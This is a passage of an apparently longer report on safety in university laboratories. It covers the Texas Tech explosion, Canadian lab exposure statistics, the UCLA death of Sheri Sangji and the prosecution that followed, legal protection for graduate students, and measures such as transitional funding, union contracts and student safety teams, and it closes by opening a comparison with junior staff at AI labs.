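Little of the knowledge relevant to the Texas Tech explosion had left the laboratory, though the case often seems like a natural example of lost knowledge. The table lists what could have prevented the explosion, based on the Chemical Safety Board's findings.

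| What would have helped | Did someone in the groups still know it? | Could they have written it down? |
|---|---|---|
| The limit was 100 milligrams | Yes, the PIs | Yes, in one line |
| A student had once made 30 grams by mistake, and the PI had split it up at once | Yes, the PI and Brown | Yes, in a paragraph |
| Ask a PI before making a larger batch | There was no such rule | Yes |
| Wetting might not make a large batch safe | Nobody had tested it | Only after an assessment |

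In the first two cases, the knowledge existed in the building but did not reach the students or did not influence them. In the other two, there was no knowledge for a departing member to take away. Missing records and rules therefore did more harm at Texas Tech than departures did.

Turnover still made the missing records more dangerous. In a group whose members never changed, the PIs could have announced the limit once and corrected anyone who misunderstood. With new students arriving every year, they had to repeat it every year or trust others to. An unwritten rule will probably fail sooner or later in a group with high turnover, while a written one can survive many departures.

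Written records work best for short, exact facts, such as a maximum quantity, a date for replacing a seal, or an account of last year's near miss. They are less useful for teaching the skills that Collins studied. A student can read that a quiet flask may be dangerous, but will recognise the problem sooner after standing beside someone who has seen it. For these skills, departures probably matter more than records, and the overlap between the person leaving and the person arriving matters most.

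Written rules also have to cover the right hazard, and people have to read them. Texas Tech's 1997 chemical safety plan required written procedures for work with substances that cause cancer, mutations or birth defects, but not for work with explosives. The PIs knew the plan existed but had not read all of it. The only safety instruction most of the department's graduate students had received was a 1991 video made for undergraduates, which they watched when they became teaching assistants.

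## Who gets hurt, and who is legally protected?

Preston Brown at Texas Tech and Thea Ekins-Coward in Hawaii were both junior researchers. But investigators write long reports mainly about dramatic accidents, so these cases don't show who gets hurt most often. Canada has better figures, but only for exposures to disease-causing microbes and toxins. Facilities there need a licence to work with most of these, and they must tell the Public Health Agency of Canada whenever somebody is exposed.

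### Exposures in Canadian laboratories

An exposure is contact, or near contact, with something that could cause illness. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 781 people exposed between 2016 and 2022. Of these, 96% developed no infection, 74% were technicians and 10% were students. The table gives the figures for 2023 from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, and for 2024 from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025).

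| Role | People exposed, 2023 | Median years of experience | People exposed, 2024 | Median years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians and technologists | 55 | 11 | 101 | 8.5 |
| Students | 20 | 2.5 | 13 | 0 |
| Researchers | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Supervisors and managers | 1 | 18 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Animal handlers | – | – | 2 | 5.5 |
| Other | 2 | 5 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Total | 85 | | 132 | |

Almost all of these people worked at the bench, and most were experienced. Nobody recorded whether the technicians had permanent contracts, but a median of 11 years' experience suggests that many were long-serving staff. Their experience did not always help, because they often did not know the hazard was there. Tran and colleagues found that people commonly opened or examined plates holding a dangerous organism on an open bench, without the protection of a ventilated safety cabinet. A technician who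 opens thousands of culture plates a year could be exposed this way many times.

The typical exposed person in Canada is an experienced technician, but in Canadian universities that person may well be a student. Hospitals and public health laboratories, which employ many technicians and probably few students, account for most of the exposed people. Academic facilities accounted for only 32 in 2023 and 19 in 2024. If every exposed student was at an academic facility, students made up 63% of the people exposed there in 2023 and 68% in 2024. These are upper limits, because some of the students may have been training in hospitals.

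At least half of the students exposed in 2024 had less than a year of laboratory experience. This fits the idea that a steady flow of beginners causes more accidents, but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how many students with more experience worked in the same laboratories.

Between 2016 and 2023, the median number of exposure incidents was six in both May and September, compared with 2.5 in June and three in August. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Seasonal Variation in Exposure Incidents* links the May peak to summer hiring, the September peak to the return of students, and the quieter months to holidays. The peaks may occur because newcomers make more mistakes, or simply because more people are in the building.

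The peaks returned in 2024, with nine incidents each in May and September, but November also had nine, and the agency's explanation does not cover that month. With only 71 incidents in the year, chance alone would produce one or two months with nine or more, so the medians over eight years are stronger evidence.

### Rates by type of employer

Universities had far more incidents per licence than private companies in 2024, but fewer than hospitals or public health laboratories.

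| Sector, 2024 | Licences | Incidents | People exposed | Incidents per 1,000 licences | People exposed per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 42 | 11 | 22 | 261.9 | 524 |
| Veterinary and animal health | 17 | 3 | 3 | 176.5 | 176 |
| Hospital | 166 | 26 | 63 | 156.6 | 380 |
| Academic | 221 | 24 | 19 | 108.6 | 86 |
| Private industry | 523 | 6 | 24 | 11.5 | 46 |

Most hospital and public health staff aren't transient students, so something other than turnover must explain their high rates. The most likely reason is that they test samples from sick people to find out what is in them.

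A rate per licence is also a poor measure of the danger to each worker, because one licence may cover a large university department and another a company with a handful of staff. If a university licence covered 100 people and a company licence covered ten, and everyone ran the same risk, the university would have ten times as many incidents per licence, which is about the gap between 108.6 and 11.5. Canada doesn't collect the number of workers, so nobody can correct for this.

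The gap also depends on what one counts. In 2024 academic facilities had about nine times as many incidents per licence as private ones, but less than twice as many exposed people, because the few private incidents each exposed four people on average. The year before, they had about 16 times as many exposed people. Such small numbers can't support a precise ratio. (The academic figures for 2024 also contain an oddity, since 24 confirmed exposures should have affected at least 24 people, not 19.)

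Reporting habits may differ too. A university with a large safety office may record a needle prick that a small company would miss, or a student may hide one that a unionised hospital technician would report the same day. In 2023, inspectors at one site found unreported exposures, some of them years old. Tran and colleagues accept that some incidents go unreported but say nobody can estimate how many.

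### "Eleven times more likely"

A much better-known claim is that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in a university laboratory than in an industrial one. Three executives from Dow, Corning and DuPont made it in a 2013 letter to Chemical & Engineering News and attributed it to statistics from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Magazines and safety reports have repeated it since.

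The number is the injury rate for whole academic institutions, including groundskeepers and dining halls, divided by the rate for the whole of Dow, so it doesn't compare laboratories directly. The journalist Jyllian Kemsley learned this from the letter's authors and Dow's head of research safety, and *A very good point by Jyllian Kemsley* (Chemjobber, 2013), a post on an industrial chemist's blog, quotes her findings. Dow's safety head added that the company's research laboratories had about the same injury rate as the rest of the company. Dow's overall rate is therefore a reasonable substitute for its laboratory rate, but this doesn't show whether the same is true of universities.

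*Source of the OSHA statement* (Wood-Black, 2016) includes a message from Edward Chainani, a safety engineer at the University of Illinois, who tried to reproduce the figure with federal labour statistics for 2014. Educational services, which include schools, had 2.1 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in both the private sector and state institutions, slightly fewer than the 2.3 in chemical manufacturing.

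Chainani's figures suggest an explanation for the ratio of 11. If universities had a rate of about 2.1, Dow's must have been about 0.2, roughly a twelfth of the average for chemical manufacturers. The ratio therefore reflects Dow's unusually low rate at least as much as the danger in universities. Dow may really have been that safe. William Banholzer, its technology chief at the time and a co-writer of the letter, told Discover's *Death in the Lab* that Dow would dismiss people who broke its safety rules. Such a policy could prevent injuries, but it could also discourage people from reporting them.

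Similar claims circulated long before the letter. A 1995 safety handbook put the accident rate in academic laboratories at 10 to 50 times the industrial rate, according to DCHAS-L's *Source of the OSHA statement* (2016), a discussion on the American Chemical Society's safety mailing list. The handbook's figure probably came from James Kaufman, who runs a safety training organisation. When Ben Owens of the University of Nevada, Reno, asked him in 2003, Kaufman gave a range of 10 to 100 times, which he said was an estimate not based on any single set of data.

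Official statistics can't replace these guesses. As a contributor to DCHAS-L pointed out, they leave out most laboratories at public universities and all injuries to students who are not employees. They also do not separate industrial laboratories from factories. Universities could therefore be considerably more dangerous than Chainani's figures imply. Surveys give some support to this, since industrial researchers report wearing eye protection and assessing risks more often than academic researchers do. Chemjobber adds that it is unfair to compare company chemists in their forties with graduate students in their twenties. Inexperience is a good reason not to blame students for getting hurt more often, but it does not make their injuries less severe.

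University laboratories are probably more dangerous than those of large, well-run chemical companies, but no estimate of how much more is reliable enough to quote as fact.

### Deaths outside North America

Deaths are too rare for comparisons of this kind, but both students and staff have died. On 26 December 2018, an explosion at Beijing Jiaotong University killed three students researching how to treat landfill wastewater. In France, Émilie Jaumain, a young technician at a public research institute, pricked her thumb in 2010 while handling equipment contaminated with prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. She died in 2019 of the human form of the disease.

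News reports are a poor way to count how many of the dead were students, because they favor sudden, visible accidents. Reporters arrive within an hour of an explosion on a campus in the capital, but an infection that takes years to appear may never be linked to a laboratory.

### The death of Sheri Sangji

The most important American case began at UCLA on 29 December 2008. Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji was 23 and had graduated in chemistry from Pomona College that May. On 13 October, while applying to law schools, she started a $46,000-a-year job as a research assistant with Patrick Harran, an organic chemist whom UCLA had recruited in July.

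Four days later, Harran watched her run a small reaction with tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reported that he thought she did a "great job". He later said she was an experienced chemist who had handled such chemicals before she came to UCLA. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, concluded that she had not handled them, either as an undergraduate or in a brief job at a drug company.

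Harran also said a senior researcher, a postdoc, had trained Sangji. The postdoc told investigators he might have given "general guidance" but could not recall any formal training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant*. The postdoc's own technique went against the manufacturer's instructions, which he had not read. Sangji had not taken UCLA's general safety course either. Harran said his assistant had told him the university did not offer it to staff in her category.

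On 30 October, a safety inspector found more than two dozen problems in Harran's four laboratories, including people working without lab coats, gloves or eye protection. Harran asked to discuss the findings after his group moved to its permanent rooms, since the temporary ones were "overcrowded and disorganized". The inspector agreed. Harran fixed some of the problems at once, but two months later the group was still in the temporary rooms and many of its members still didn't wear lab coats.

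On 22 December, a reaction exploded in the face of another UCLA chemist, a graduate student who was wearing no lab coat, gloves or proper eye protection. A week later, with the campus nearly empty for the holidays, Harran asked Sangji to repeat her October reaction at three times the scale.

Sangji used a plastic syringe with a needle about two inches long to draw the liquid from its bottle. The manufacturer recommended a needle at least a foot long. With a long needle she could have clamped the bottle upright, but the investigator thought the short one had forced her to tip the bottle with one hand and pull the plunger with the other. The plunger came out, and the liquid ignited on her hands and her synthetic sweater. The emergency shower was within a few feet of her, but she ran away from it. One postdoc tried to smother the flames with his lab coat, and another ran to fetch Harran. Nobody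 in the group had practised what to do in a fire. Sangji had burns over more than 40% of her body and died on 16 January 2009.

### The charges and how they ended

In May 2009, Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875 for failures in training, record-keeping, protective clothing and accident prevention. Of this, $18,000 was for the missing lab coat. The total was the largest of seven recent fines for accidents at research laboratories and chemical or biotechnology companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*.

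Cal/OSHA also has a bureau that examines every worker's death for possible crimes. Its investigator, Brian Baudendistel, was far harsher in a 95-page report that December. He wrote that Harran had "simply disregarded the open and obvious dangers" and that UCLA managed safety so poorly that its required safety plans barely existed in practice. He recommended charges of involuntary manslaughter and felony violations of the labour code.

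Two years later, the Los Angeles district attorney charged Harran and the university's governing board, the regents, under the labour code only. Each initially faced three felony counts, and Harran could have gone to prison for up to four and a half years. These were apparently the first American criminal charges over an accident in a university laboratory.

Kevin Reed, UCLA's vice-chancellor for legal affairs, countered that Sangji was a trained chemist who had already done the experiment safely and had chosen not to wear the protective gear available. Many academics thought that Harran had done nothing unusual, and they were probably right. The first Cal/OSHA investigation had also found no wilful violation. But however skilled Sangji was, an inspector had told Harran in writing that his group was not wearing lab coats, and he had postponed the meeting about it.

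The regents settled in July 2012, and the district attorney dropped the charges against them. They accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory, promised safety measures at every campus and endowed a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name. The Los Angeles Times' *UC regents strike plea deal in UCLA chemistry lab death* (2012) quotes their acceptance of responsibility. Reed still told UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2012), that the death was "a tragedy but not a crime".

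Harran reached his own agreement in June 2014. He also accepted responsibility for the conditions but did not plead guilty to any charge. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if, over five years, he taught chemistry to disadvantaged students in the summers, did 800 hours of community service at UCLA's hospitals and paid $10,000 to the burn centre where Sangji died. The university had spent nearly $4.5 million on his defence.

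A judge dismissed the case on 6 September 2018, nine months early and against the prosecutors' wishes, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. Harran's lawyer said he had met every condition. Sangji's family had planned to speak at the final hearing but didn't learn of the dismissal until five days later, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

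### Employee, not student

Sangji was a paid member of staff and belonged to a union, although some accounts wrongly describe her as a student. Scientific American's *Danger in School Labs*, for example, refers to an earlier accident involving "another student". Almost everything that happened after the fire depended on her employment and union membership. Cal/OSHA protects employees, its special bureau investigates the deaths of workers, and the felony complaint alleged a violation "causing the death of an employee". Her union joined her family in pressing Cal/OSHA to investigate further.

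Discover states that Cal/OSHA would have had no jurisdiction if she had been a student. This is right for an unpaid student but too simple for a graduate student on a salary, because jurisdiction depends on whether the university employs the person. In November 2007, a UCLA graduate student without a lab coat spilled ethanol near a flame and spent a week in the same burn centre. Cal/OSHA later cited UCLA for failing to report that accident, which suggests that the agency regarded him as an employee, although UCLA contested the citation.

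Even if the victim had not been an employee, the district attorney could in principle have considered a manslaughter charge, because manslaughter does not depend on who employed the victim. But no safety agency would have been required to investigate, and a prosecutor would have had much less evidence.

Employment status also complicated the prosecution. Harran's lawyers argued that the labour code did not apply to him because Sangji's employer was the university. An appeals court asked for written arguments, but the 2014 agreement came before it could rule. The courts therefore never settled whether a PI is personally liable under these laws for the people in the laboratory.

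### Who counts as an employee?

Federal safety law covers employees of private universities, but not people who work for a state or local government. About half of the states, including California and Hawaii, run their own safety agencies that do cover them. Texas does not, so OSHA had no authority over the 2010 injury of Preston Brown, a graduate student at Texas Tech, a state university, and would have had none if he had been a permanent technician. In such states, OSHA does not cover state university researchers, whether they are students or permanent employees.

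Whether a student counts as an employee can make a large difference to their legal protection, and universities disagree about which students do. In October 2025, members of the American Chemical Society's safety mailing list discussed whether a university had to record a student's allergic reaction as a workplace illness. Klane (2025) wrote in *Sensitization Event* that paid graduate students usually count as employees under safety law and unpaid undergraduates do not. A colleague at the University of Texas at Dallas had learned that students were not covered at all.

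At the University of California, Davis, whether an injured student counts as an employee depends on how the student is paid and what they were doing. McCoy (2025), who manages safety in the university's chemistry department, writes in *Sensitization Event* that a student paid from a research grant counts as an employee when injured in a research laboratory. A student paid as a teaching assistant counts as an employee while teaching, but not in the research laboratory. Two students could therefore suffer the same injury in the same research laboratory, and only the one paid from a grant would count as an injured employee.

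The same student can also move in and out of coverage. Martin (2025), a chemist who took part in the discussion, worked out from her sources of pay that she might have counted as an employee in her research laboratory for only one summer of a five-year doctorate, though the hazards presumably stayed the same throughout. Many doctoral students live mainly on teaching assistantships or fellowships, so her situation is not rare.

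The table sets out how the main American protections usually apply. State laws and universities' own policies create many exceptions.

| Person | Safety law | Workers' compensation | Protection from retaliation under safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician or employed postdoc, private university | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, state university in a state whose own agency covers public staff | Yes, state agency | Usually | Yes, under state law |
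| The same, state university elsewhere | No | Usually | No, though a state whistleblower law may help |
| Graduate student paid to do research | Usually, where the employer is covered | Varies | If an employee of a covered university |
| Teaching assistant, while doing thesis research | Often not | Varies | Uncertain |
| Graduate student or postdoc on a fellowship stipend | Often not | Often not | Often not |
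| Unpaid undergraduate | No | Usually not | No |

A fellowship makes a postdoc less dependent on the PI, but the postdoc may lose legal protection for reporting a hazard.

Workers' compensation pays for an injured employee's treatment and part of their lost wages, but generally rules out a lawsuit. Someone who isn't an employee may receive nothing automatically but can sue, as Ekins-Coward did, though the case can take years and the result is uncertain. Being an employee is nearly always better for a minor injury, but for a lost arm, workers' compensation may pay much less than a successful lawsuit.

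These gaps also distort injury records. Universities have to log injuries to employees, so injuries to students who don't count as employees may be missing. Recorded injuries can also be hard to trace to junior researchers. *Analysis of injury data to improve safety and training* (2017), a study of one university's injury reports, put postdocs in a category called "Other", along with interns, labourers and seed analysts.

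### Unions and retaliation

In 2016, the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union rights at private employers, ruled that graduate students who teach or do research for pay at private universities are employees under labour law. They can form unions, and the law protects them when they complain together about working conditions, including unsafe ones. A student who complains alone about a private worry may not have this protection. The board could also reverse the ruling, as it had already changed its position on the same question in 2000 and 2004. State universities follow state law, which lets graduate researchers bargain collectively in some states, such as California, but not in others.

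None of this makes a student an employee under safety law. A graduate worker can have a union contract and still work in a laboratory over which the safety agency has no power, although the contract may give them another way to complain.

Safety law forbids employers to punish workers who report hazards. In California, Cal/OSHA refers workers with retaliation complaints to a separate state office. Under the federal safety law, a worker has just 30 days after the punishment to complain, and only the Labor Department can take the employer to court.

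These rules suit a factory worker who reports a broken machine guard and is fired days later. They are much less useful to a postdoc whose contract runs out, and least useful when the retaliation is a lukewarm reference. A scientist who misses out on a faculty job three years later wouldn't know when the 30 days began.

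## What reduces dependence or preserves safety knowledge in universities?

Some universities pay students while they look for a new supervisor, which the law doesn't require. Some unions have negotiated other routes for reports and complaints. Other measures are meant to keep know-how in the laboratory when people leave. Hardly anyone has measured whether any of these measures prevent injuries.

### Paying students to change supervisors

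In March 2021, MIT began to guarantee pay to doctoral students who leave an adviser after a serious conflict. Students had campaigned for this by describing how leaving could harm them. One student's adviser had written a negative reference letter that prevented a move to another programme, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *MIT Offers Financial Lifeline to Graduate Students Seeking Escape From Toxic Advisers*.

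MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support* sets out the current terms. A student first meets a coordinator, a member of the department's staff or faculty who acts as the student's advocate. A student who distrusts the department can go to a central coordinator instead. The department then pays the student for up to one semester, with money the old supervisor doesn't control. The student doesn't have to prove that there was a conflict. Coordinators can also help the student find other people to write references.

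The money should be especially useful to foreign doctoral students, who can change supervisors without losing their visa status but may not be able to live without the stipend. References are harder to replace. In the invented example of the faulty equipment, the researcher gained 0.5 units from reporting and had a 2% risk of losing 100. Reporting would benefit the researcher only if that loss fell below 25, so a scheme would have to remove more than three-quarters of the harm. A semester's pay can't do that for a student who loses a reference, and a substitute referee may know the student's work less well.

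The scheme also excludes postdocs and wasn't designed for safety disputes. It focuses on behaviour that could amount to harassment, discrimination, aggression or another breach of MIT policy. That might include a PI breaking a safety rule but not politely disagreeing about a risk.

A review described in MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support Program* (2023) found that every department had a coordinator and that feedback was "overwhelmingly positive". About half of the adviser changes involved financial support, but every student needed advice on how to make the change. Most departments had already offered some help before 2021, but many students hadn't known about it. Telling students about existing help may therefore achieve a good deal at little cost. However, MIT was reviewing its own program and did not measure whether students reported more hazards.

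Dartmouth offers a full term of similar funding, and UC San Diego's *PhD Student Guaranteed Transitional Support* describes a scheme for engineering students. UCLA's *Transitional Position Program for Graduate Student Employees* (2025) set much stricter terms.

| | MIT | UCLA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Guaranteed to eligible students | A committee chooses among applicants |
| Evidence of a conflict | No proof needed | A written statement and a supporting memo from the department |
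| New supervisor | The student can look for one while on the money | The memo should name one |
| Time with the old supervisor | No minimum stated | At least three quarters |
| When to apply | Any time | By 1 August |
| Length of support | Up to a semester, sometimes longer | One quarter |

A first-year student at UCLA who was afraid of a reactor would have had to work beside it for most of a year before applying and then ask the PI's colleagues for support. The programme is more useful to students who already have somewhere else to go.

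Even a generous scheme can leave the hazard in place, because when a student moves to a safer group, a newcomer takes over the reactor. MIT partly addresses this by having coordinators tell the department head about potentially unhealthy situations, so the head can look for patterns.

### Reports that bypass the PI

The *Recommendations* from APLU, an association of American public universities, advise institutions to let junior researchers raise concerns with the safety office or a safety committee as well as with their supervisor.

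A contract that requires students to report dangerous conditions can make a report look less like an accusation against the PI, because the student can truthfully say it was required. The 2023 to 2026 agreement between MIT and its graduate student union (MIT and MIT GSU, 2023) required graduate employees to report dangerous conditions to both their supervisor and the department's safety coordinator. Any employee could also ask the safety office to evaluate their workplace, and MIT had to carry out the resulting recommendations or provide other space as soon as practicable.

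Under a rule like this, a second person would have heard Thea Ekins-Coward's report of electric shocks in Hawaii. That person might also have missed the danger, but shocks from a tank of hydrogen and oxygen would have been harder to overlook than the tank alone.

People also have to trust the second person they can report to. About 40% of MIT's graduate workers said they had experienced harassment or discrimination there, but only a small fraction had contacted the office responsible, according to the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2023). Students complained that the office was often slow and ineffective. That office doesn't handle lab safety, but a safety office with the same reputation would probably receive few reports too.

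Anonymous forms for reporting near misses have disappointed several of the people who set them up. For *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*, Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik interviewed 16 teams of students and postdocs who work on safety in their departments. Several said that students described near misses in casual conversation but did not submit them. Many teams gave fear of retaliation as the main reason, and said students believed that the details would identify them even on an anonymous form. The other common reasons were lack of interest and students' belief that nothing dangerous ever happened in their own laboratory.

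This is some of the most direct evidence that fear discourages people in university laboratories from reporting, though it comes from team leaders describing other people's motives. It also suggests a limit to anonymity, because a form that leaves out the equipment and the date protects the reporter but keeps the safety office from finding the equipment.

A thesis committee could provide another route, because its members already know the student and can judge the work. It would need to meet the student without the supervisor and have the power to move the project or approve the thesis over the supervisor's objection. MIT's 2023 review lists a weaker version, a second thesis adviser who shares control of the student's academic work, among its ways to prevent retaliation. A second adviser could also write a well-informed reference. But committee members are the supervisor's colleagues and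 may not want to fight over someone else's student.

### What a union contract adds

Like federal safety law, the MIT contract forbade retaliation for reporting hazards and set a 30-day time limit for complaints. But it also let the union take a dispute to an outside arbitrator, and the 30 days ran from when the person could reasonably have known about the event, which helps when retaliation is hard to see.

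A complaint went first to the head of the department, then to a dean, then to the vice chancellor. If everyone used all the time allowed, the vice chancellor's answer would come 141 days after the complaint, and arbitration would start only after that. In an emergency the union could go straight to the vice chancellor, who still had up to 60 days to meet the people involved and reply. These delays are tolerable in a dispute about a cancelled appointment, but the process is too slow to help with a leaking gas line, for which the safety evaluation is the better tool.

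Union contracts protect students least in academic matters, where a PI's power lasts longest. MIT says in its *Update on GSU negotiations* that it does not have to negotiate them. The 2023 contract barred the arbitrator from ordering any academic remedy, even in discrimination cases. A union can therefore contest a dismissal much more easily than a refusal to let a student graduate. The contract did help students leave a PI, since it included transitional funding for people changing advisers, according to The Tech (2023), MIT's student newspaper.

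MIT and the union reached a tentative second contract shortly before a strike planned for 12 November 2026, and members had until 15 November to vote on it. They had settled the health and safety article weeks earlier, according to bargaining updates from MIT GSU. The disputes that nearly caused the strike were mainly about pay, health insurance, foreign workers and the rule that everyone covered by the contract must pay the union. Safety clauses may be among the easier things for a graduate union to win, perhaps because they largely repeat what a university already promises.

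Other unions have found independent arbitration harder to get. Harvard's graduate workers struck twice in 2026, and their demands included outside arbitrators for harassment and discrimination cases. The first strike lasted 40 days and ended without a contract, according to Boston 25 News' *Harvard University Graduate Student Union end 40-day strike* (2026). At Columbia, the two sides tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration in April 2026, but the university seemed unwilling to accept substantive terms on "power-based harassment", according to the union's own account, *4/8/2026 Bargaining session* (Student Workers of Columbia, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania reached a tentative first contract with about 3,400 graduate workers in February 2026, and it includes written workplace protections, according to PhillyVoice's *Penn officials, graduate student workers reach tentative deal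 after nearly 2 years* (2026).

Some graduate workers have lost union coverage. Harvard removed more than 900 people from the union's bargaining unit in July 2025, arguing that students paid by stipend were not employees, according to Truthout's *Grad Students Strike at Harvard, University With $68 Billion Endowment* (2026). At MIT, the contract excludes students who have only a fellowship. *Local 256 Organizing for Fair Workplace Protections and Benefits, Not Austerity*, published by UE, the union's national body, reports that there are over a thousand such students and that MIT plans to move more students onto fellowships because of federal funding cuts. Students who are moved would lose the contract's right to a safety evaluation and its ban on retaliation.

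### Student safety teams

The best-known attempt to give junior researchers a collective voice began at the University of Minnesota in 2012. Scientists from the chemical company Dow had been working on joint projects in university laboratories. They were surprised by the conditions and asked their headquarters whether Dow could help, and the company approached several universities.

The University of Minnesota's departments of chemistry and of chemical engineering and materials science already required every laboratory to have a graduate student or postdoc as its safety officer. The departments recruited seven volunteers from this group to study safety practices and attitudes with mentors from Dow. The resulting Joint Safety Team soon had 62 safety officers, according to the university's *Dow + U = lab safety*. Its members toured laboratories and reported what they saw to the PIs, put up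 signs about hazards and protective equipment, sent out safety updates and ran a clean-up week. Minnesota Daily reported that some faculty at first thought the effort unnecessary or too time-consuming, though the team's chair said support was improving.

Teams elsewhere, mostly in chemistry departments, copied the idea. Their typical projects include practice inspections by students from other groups, short safety talks before seminars, and stickers marking equipment that people should touch only with gloves on. Most projects cost tens or hundreds of dollars, and a few teams have a yearly budget of $1,000 to $5,000. The safety office and the PIs remain responsible for enforcing rules and for training.

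A safety team can reduce students' dependence on their PI in two ways. If it tells a department head that students in six laboratories are working alone at night, no single PI can easily tell who complained. Team members also get to know faculty and safety staff outside their own group, some of whom could later write them a reference. But the students who most need a team may find it hardest to join, since they look to their PI for direction on how to spend their time. The teams told Martin and colleagues that recruitment was their biggest problem, and limited faculty support was among the next most common.

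The teams are meant to offset turnover, but they also suffer from it. *Resources for Improving Safety Culture, Training, and Awareness in the Academic Laboratory* (Bruch, 2022) reports that enthusiasm dropped at Minnesota when the first safety officers graduated. The department responded with small salary bonuses for the team's officers and a paid teaching-assistant post. Another university pays a final-year doctoral student to run its team. Most teams also rely on a "champion", who is a permanent staff or faculty member or a company contact and stays after the founders leave.

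All 16 teams in the interviews were active. Other teams had gone dormant, so a department that starts a team is less likely to keep it going than these examples suggest.

### Keeping know-how when people leave

The most direct remedy for turnover is to employ long-term staff, such as a laboratory manager. In the group of five doctoral students and two postdocs described earlier, a member leaves every seven or eight months. A manager who stayed for ten years would see about 16 departures and could warn each newcomer about problems such as a sticking valve. The manager could also check each day that people wear eye protection. According to AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, people wear it more consistently when someone monitors them.

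Permanent staff usually cost a PI more than another student would, and employing them doesn't guarantee safety. Most of the people exposed to microbes in Canadian laboratories were experienced technicians, and a manager whose salary comes from the PI's grant has much the same reason as a postdoc to keep quiet about safety problems.

Having the person leaving overlap with their successor costs less. MIT has one of the few explicit limits on handovers. When a student changes supervisors, the old PI can ask them to train a replacement and organise data, normally for no more than 15 hours a week over four weeks. Sixty hours is enough for the student and the successor to run a dangerous reaction together several times, if the successor has already arrived. Students often leave in summer and newcomers start in September, so many groups would have to pay either the departing student or the newcomer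 for an extra month or two.

A departing student who writes the SOP alone may leave out things they now do automatically. It is better to have the successor follow the SOP while the departing student watches, steps in when necessary, and notes each place where that happened.

Someone outside the group can also spot gaps. At Minnesota, PIs pair up each year to review each other's SOPs. A visiting PI at Texas Tech could have asked where the group had written down its 100-milligram limit. Bruch also describes one chemistry group's checklists for closing the laboratory at night, shutting down in an emergency and dealing with faults in sealed glove boxes. They cover only the steps that people often forget or that cause the most trouble, so a newcomer might read them.

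New students at Texas Tech could have learned about the two earlier incidents from an archive of accidents and near misses. Several researchers have built accident databases, but contributions are voluntary and the records are incomplete, according to Ménard and Trant. An archive also can't preserve near misses that students are too afraid of the PI to report.

### Making PIs answer for safety

Most of these measures require little of a PI who doesn't care about safety. After Sheri Sangji's death, Neal Langerman, a former chair of the American Chemical Society's safety division, proposed that universities consider accident reports and compliance with safety rules when deciding on promotion, tenure and departmental resources. He also wanted funders and prize committees to turn down PIs with poor safety records. As of 2020, Ménard and Trant knew of no institution that had done this, and of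 no PI who had lost a job or funding because of a poor safety record.

Many PIs object that safety rules take time and infringe academic freedom. In a survey that Ménard and Trant cite, 15% of researchers thought safety regulations interfered with productivity, and 23% thought they impeded discovery. Some scientists also regard safety staff as outsiders who care more about paperwork than danger. The inspection in Hawaii showed that this complaint has some basis. It is a reason to use inspectors who understand the chemistry, but a poor argument for exempting PIs.

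A better objection is that penalties could discourage reports. Suppose two groups each have ten near misses in a year, and one reports eight while the other reports one. A promotion committee that counted reported incidents would favour the second PI, and everyone would learn not to report. Students would also have more reason to fear reporting, because each report would threaten the PI's career as well as the experiment.

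Universities could avoid much of this by judging PIs by what they do. A committee could ask whether a PI had assessed the risks of new experiments, kept SOPs up to date and fixed the problems that students reported. It could penalise a PI for hiding an accident and give credit for reporting one. Martin and colleagues also suggest that faculty who support a safety team should get credit for it as service to the university, although service usually counts for less than research or teaching.

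### How good is the evidence?

Ménard and Trant found that studies of safety programmes in both teaching and research laboratories rarely had a control group. Researchers usually introduced several measures at once, at one university, and then evaluated their own work. If a department starts a safety team, new training and stricter inspections in the same year, nobody can tell which of them made a difference. In one study that did examine particular training sessions, undergraduates reported better knowledge and attitudes, but their behaviour did not become safer.

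The evidence for student teams has the same weakness. Bruch writes that the Minnesota team "noticeably improved" the safety culture, but gives no injury figures. Martin and colleagues found that teams mostly judged an event by whether it took place and how many people came. Attendance may reflect interest, but it doesn't show whether labs became safer.

Counting reports is better, though an increase may be a sign of success if people have become less afraid to report. Serious injuries are a useful check because they are hard to hide. If near-miss reports triple while the number of people needing hospital treatment stays the same, people are most likely speaking up more. If both rise together, the work may have become more dangerous.

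Serious injuries are too rare, though, to show quickly whether a reform works. If a reform cut the number of people a large department sends to hospital from four a year to two, the department would need at least six years of records from before the reform and six from after it to have a 50% chance of ruling out luck. By then, nearly all the students who were there when the reform began would have graduated.

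## Do junior staff at AI labs depend on their employers in the same way?

Junior staff at AI labs mostly don't depend on their employers the way graduate students and postdocs do. A junior researcher at a leading AI company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is well paid, can usually find another job and doesn't need one supervisor's recommendation letters for the next ten years. Employees do depend on the company itself, through unvested shares and confidentiality terms that can outlast the job. People on short fellowships and residencies are in a position much closer to a postdoc's.

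### Pay, job offers and managers

The median postdoc paid from a grant earns about $62,200 a year. A researcher employed by a large American AI lab generally earns several times as much, not counting shares. Higher pay makes it easier to save, and someone who can live on savings for a year has much less to fear from dismissal.

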